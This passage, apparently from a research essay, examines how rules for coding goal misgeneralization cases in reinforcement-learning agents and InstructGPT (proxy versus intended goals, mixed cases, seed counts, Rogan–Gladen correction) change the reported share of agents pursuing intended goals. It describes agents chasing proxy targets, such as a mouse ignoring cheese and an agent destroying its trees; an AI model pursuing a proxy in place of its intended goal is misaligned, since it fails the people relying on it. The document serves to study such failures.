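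Entries in the mixed class follow the researchers' descriptions of the behaviour, since so few researchers give rates. Langosco and colleagues mention separately that the Maze II mouse sometimes got stuck, so it probably went to the line in the 11 or so runs where it did not go to the gem. The Keys and Chests agent visits chests as well as keys. Shah and colleagues place the Monster Gridworld agent in the middle of a spectrum. The Tree Gridworld agent pursues each goal at a different stage of training.

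### The share under each rule

The share in the next table excludes cases that the rule could not code. The range shows what the share would be if those cases were all proxy cases or all intended ones. The last two rows use the entries for the mixed class but treat the mixed cases differently.

| Rule | Intended | Proxy | Mixed | Not determinable | Intended share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
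| Ever pursues the proxy | 0 | 9 | n/a | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Majority | 0 | 6 | n/a | 3 | 0% | 0–33% |
| Above chance | 1 | 3 | n/a | 5 | 25% | 11–67% |
| Separate mixed class | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 0–11% |
| Mixed cases excluded | 0 | 4 | n/a | 1 | 0% | 0–20% |
| Mixed cases counted as intended | 4 | 4 | n/a | 1 | 50% | 44–56% |

Four of the six rows give 0%, but those figures are not all based on the same cases. The strictest rule includes all nine. Excluding the mixed cases leaves four and removes the agents most likely to change the result.

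The above-chance rule is the most lenient of the standard rules and the hardest to apply. Its 25% comes from one intended case out of four, the Tree Gridworld agent at the end of its training. If a coder looked at that agent shortly before it destroyed its trees, the share would probably be 0 of 4.

Redefining the intended target also changes the count. If the Maze II designers had wanted yellow objects, the majority share would rise from 0 of 6 to 1 of 6, even though the mice would behave the same way.

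The tally also depends on which cases are included. Shah and colleagues suggest in an appendix that some failures of image classifiers can be seen as goal misgeneralization. One classifier predicted "wolf" whenever a picture had snow in it, because all its training pictures of wolves did. Another was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if a ruler was beside it, and a third was more likely to find pneumonia in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. On these descriptions, the wolf classifier is a proxy case and the two medical ones are mixed. Adding the three would make twelve cases, six of them mixed, and the share would range from 0% to 50% if InstructGPT counts as a proxy case.

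### One maze game, fifteen networks

The Maze I row describes network 1, the mouse trained with the cheese exactly in the corner. A coder who knew the game mainly from Mini and colleagues' work might enter network 5 instead. Another might enter all fifteen networks, since each is a separately trained agent.

| Entry for Maze I | Ever pursues the proxy | Majority | Mixed counted as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
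| Network 1 | 0 of 9 (0%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Network 5 | 0 of 9 (0%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| All fifteen networks | 0 of 23 (0%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 17 of 22 (77%) |

The last row requires some assumptions, because Mini and colleagues published regression coefficients for networks 3 to 15 but a success rate only for network 5. Networks 1 and 2 count as proxy cases, and network 5 counts as an intended case because its success rate is 71.4%. Success rises with the size of the training block, so networks 6 to 15 probably do at least as well as network 5, which gives eleven intended cases under the majority rule. Networks 3 and 4 cannot be classified.

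The row's figure under the "ever" rule depends on the assumption that every network sometimes goes to the corner, which is likely, since even network 15 does. Its figure in the "mixed" column depends on the assumption that networks 3 to 15 all pursue both targets some of the time.

Under the majority rule, the intended share rises from 0% to 61% because of how one game, Maze I, is entered. Its fifteen networks share a design, a training method and a kind of maze, and differ mainly in where the cheese was during training. They are useful for studying the effect of the training block, but are not fifteen independent pieces of evidence about trained agents. If each game counted once, and Maze I counted as the fraction of its coded networks that were intended (11 of 13, or about 0.85), the intended share under the majority rule would be about 0.85 out of 6, or 14%.

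Maze II could distort the tally even more. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* simplified the game, which cut a training run from 40 hours to about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, and trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed. When the test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred it, while others still preferred the gem.

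The researchers attribute this to how images encode colour. Yellow combines the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on the green channel will tend to prefer a green line to a yellow gem, which can look like a preference for shape. If a coder entered all 100 agents, they would make up 100 of 108 entries, and the overall share would depend largely on whether the test line was red or green.

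A collection therefore needs a rule for what counts as one case, and the coder should choose it before looking at the labels. A reasonable rule is to have one entry per game and training set-up, and to report the results for different seeds within that entry.

### Bounds from the mixed cases

A reader can see how much the treatment of mixed agents matters without choosing a rule. Let I be the number of clearly intended cases, m the number of mixed cases and n the total. Counting every mixed case as a proxy case gives the lowest possible share, and counting every one as intended gives the highest:

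I/n ≤ intended share ≤ (I + m)/n.

This range is m/n wide. In the nine-case table, I is 0 and m is 4, so the share lies between 0% and 44% if InstructGPT counts as a proxy case. If InstructGPT could be coded either way, the upper bound rises to 5 of 9, or 56%.

This range is different from sampling uncertainty, which comes from having only a few cases. A simple way to include sampling uncertainty is to start by treating every possible share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After I intended cases out of n, the best estimate of the chance that the next case is intended is

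(I + 1)/(n + 2).

With no cases, this estimate is one half. With 0 intended cases out of 9, it is 1/11, or 9%, which is more sensible than concluding from nine failures that success is impossible. With 4 out of 9, it is 5/11, or 45%. The table also includes a collection ten times as large with the same proportions. The 95% ranges treat the cases as independent random draws.

| Intended cases | Estimate for the next case | 95% range |
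|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 9% | 0–31% |
| 4 of 9 | 45% | 19–74% |
| 0 of 90 | 1% | 0–4% |
| 40 of 90 | 45% | 35–55% |

With nine cases, sampling uncertainty is about as large as the disagreement over coding, and the 95% ranges from the two coding rules overlap, but with ninety they are far apart. A reader shown only "1%, with a range of 0% to 4%" would think the question was nearly settled, while another coder could report 45% from the same ninety agents. A larger collection therefore makes it more important to report both the low and the high estimate.

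### Correcting for miscoding

Some disagreements between coders come from ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a video or failing to see that a character swerved to get a coin. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and one standard solution is the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Applied to agents, it uses two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of truly intended agents that the coder labels "intended". Specificity is the share of true proxy agents that the coder labels "proxy". If the true intended share is π, the share the coder observes is

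observed = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

The first term counts intended agents with the right label, and the second counts proxy agents with the wrong one. Solving for π gives

π = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a coder labels 30% of agents "intended", with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The corrected share is (0.30 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14. Of 1,000 agents, about 143 truly pursue the intended goal, and the coder labels 129 of them correctly. The coder also labels 171 of the 857 proxy agents "intended", so more than half of the 300 "intended" labels are wrong.

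This is the formula used earlier to correct the CoinRun rates for chance. There, the chance rate replaced 1 − specificity and the competent coin-seeker's rate replaced sensitivity. The formula also works for the simplified Maze II experiments. Agents on their way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated picking up an object first in 80% of runs as a full preference for it. If an agent picks up the line first in 35% of runs, its corrected preference for the line is (0.35 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 25%.

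The correction is sensitive to errors in its inputs. If the coder's specificity were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the corrected share in the first example would be zero, and at 0.9 it would be 25%. The formula can also give impossible results. Under the strictest rule, the observed share in the nine-case table is 0%, which the same error rates would change to −29%. A coder with a specificity of 0.8 should mislabel about one in five proxy agents as "intended", so nine proxy labels out of nine suggest that the error rates do not apply to these cases or that the sample is too small.

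Mixed agents cause a more basic problem. Sensitivity and specificity compare the coder's label with a true label, but a mouse that goes to the cheese in seven mazes out of ten has no true binary label until somebody chooses a rule for converting that rate into one.

To see what happens if a researcher uses the correction anyway, take the earlier example of 1,000 agents, of which 300 are intended, 300 proxy and 400 mixed. A strict coder, who labels the mixed agents "proxy", reports an intended share of 30%, and a lenient coder, who labels them "intended", reports 70%. Both apply their rules without error.

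If we treat the strict labels as the truth, the lenient coder has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 300/700, or 0.43, and the correction turns 70% into 30%. If we treat the lenient labels as the truth, the strict coder has a sensitivity of 0.43 and a specificity of 1, and the correction turns 30% into 70%. The formula converts one coder's percentage into the other's, but neither it nor a more careful measurement of the error rates can determine which rule is right.

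The correction is still useful once a coder has fixed the rule. If "intended" means reaching the cheese in more than half of a specified set of mazes, every agent has a true label, and the coder can use long test runs on a few agents to find out how often quick coding gets that label wrong.

### Rare failures and strict labels

Reporting a fraction instead of a label avoids most of these problems, but it may make rare, dangerous behaviour look negligible. An agent with a pursuit share of 0.99 sounds safe, even if the other 1% are the situations where a failure does the most damage. The harm from a failure also varies between agents.

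A behaviour can also be rare because few agents show it. For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed, and tested each one on 11 pairs of objects. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. It would make up about 0.2% of an average over all the agents. If the true rate is one in 512, a study of 100 agents has an 82% chance of including none like it, and a researcher would need about 1,530 agents for a 95% chance of finding one.

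This is a good argument against reporting only an average, but a weaker one for replacing the average with a strict label, since a "proxy" label doesn't show how often or where the agent fails, or how much harm results. A strict label would not have helped with the unusual agent either, because no coding rule can label behaviour that nobody tested. Reporting the fraction with the worst rate in any context, the number of tests and the harm from each failure answers most of the objection.

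The opposite objection is that strict rules classify nearly every agent as a proxy case. In the nine-case table, a mouse that ignores the cheese, an agent that eventually learns to conserve its trees, and a language model that gave one bad answer all get the same label under the strict rule. With enough testing, any agent that picks its actions partly at random would probably get that label too. The rule would also hide real improvements, such as the effect of moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, because an agent that still runs past a single coin remains a "proxy" case.

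Defenders of strict rules can reply that the rules are meant to be demanding, and that a rule most agents fail may be an accurate warning when one failure would be a disaster. They can also make the rule depend less on the amount of testing by fixing the number of tests and the failure rate to be ruled out. For example, about 3,000 tests without a failure would rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, at least for situations like the ones tested.

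That reply works for a decision about a particular agent, where somebody can say which failure would be a disaster. It doesn't justify using the strict rule to count cases, because if every case is coded "proxy", we can't use the tally to tell whether one training method is better than another.
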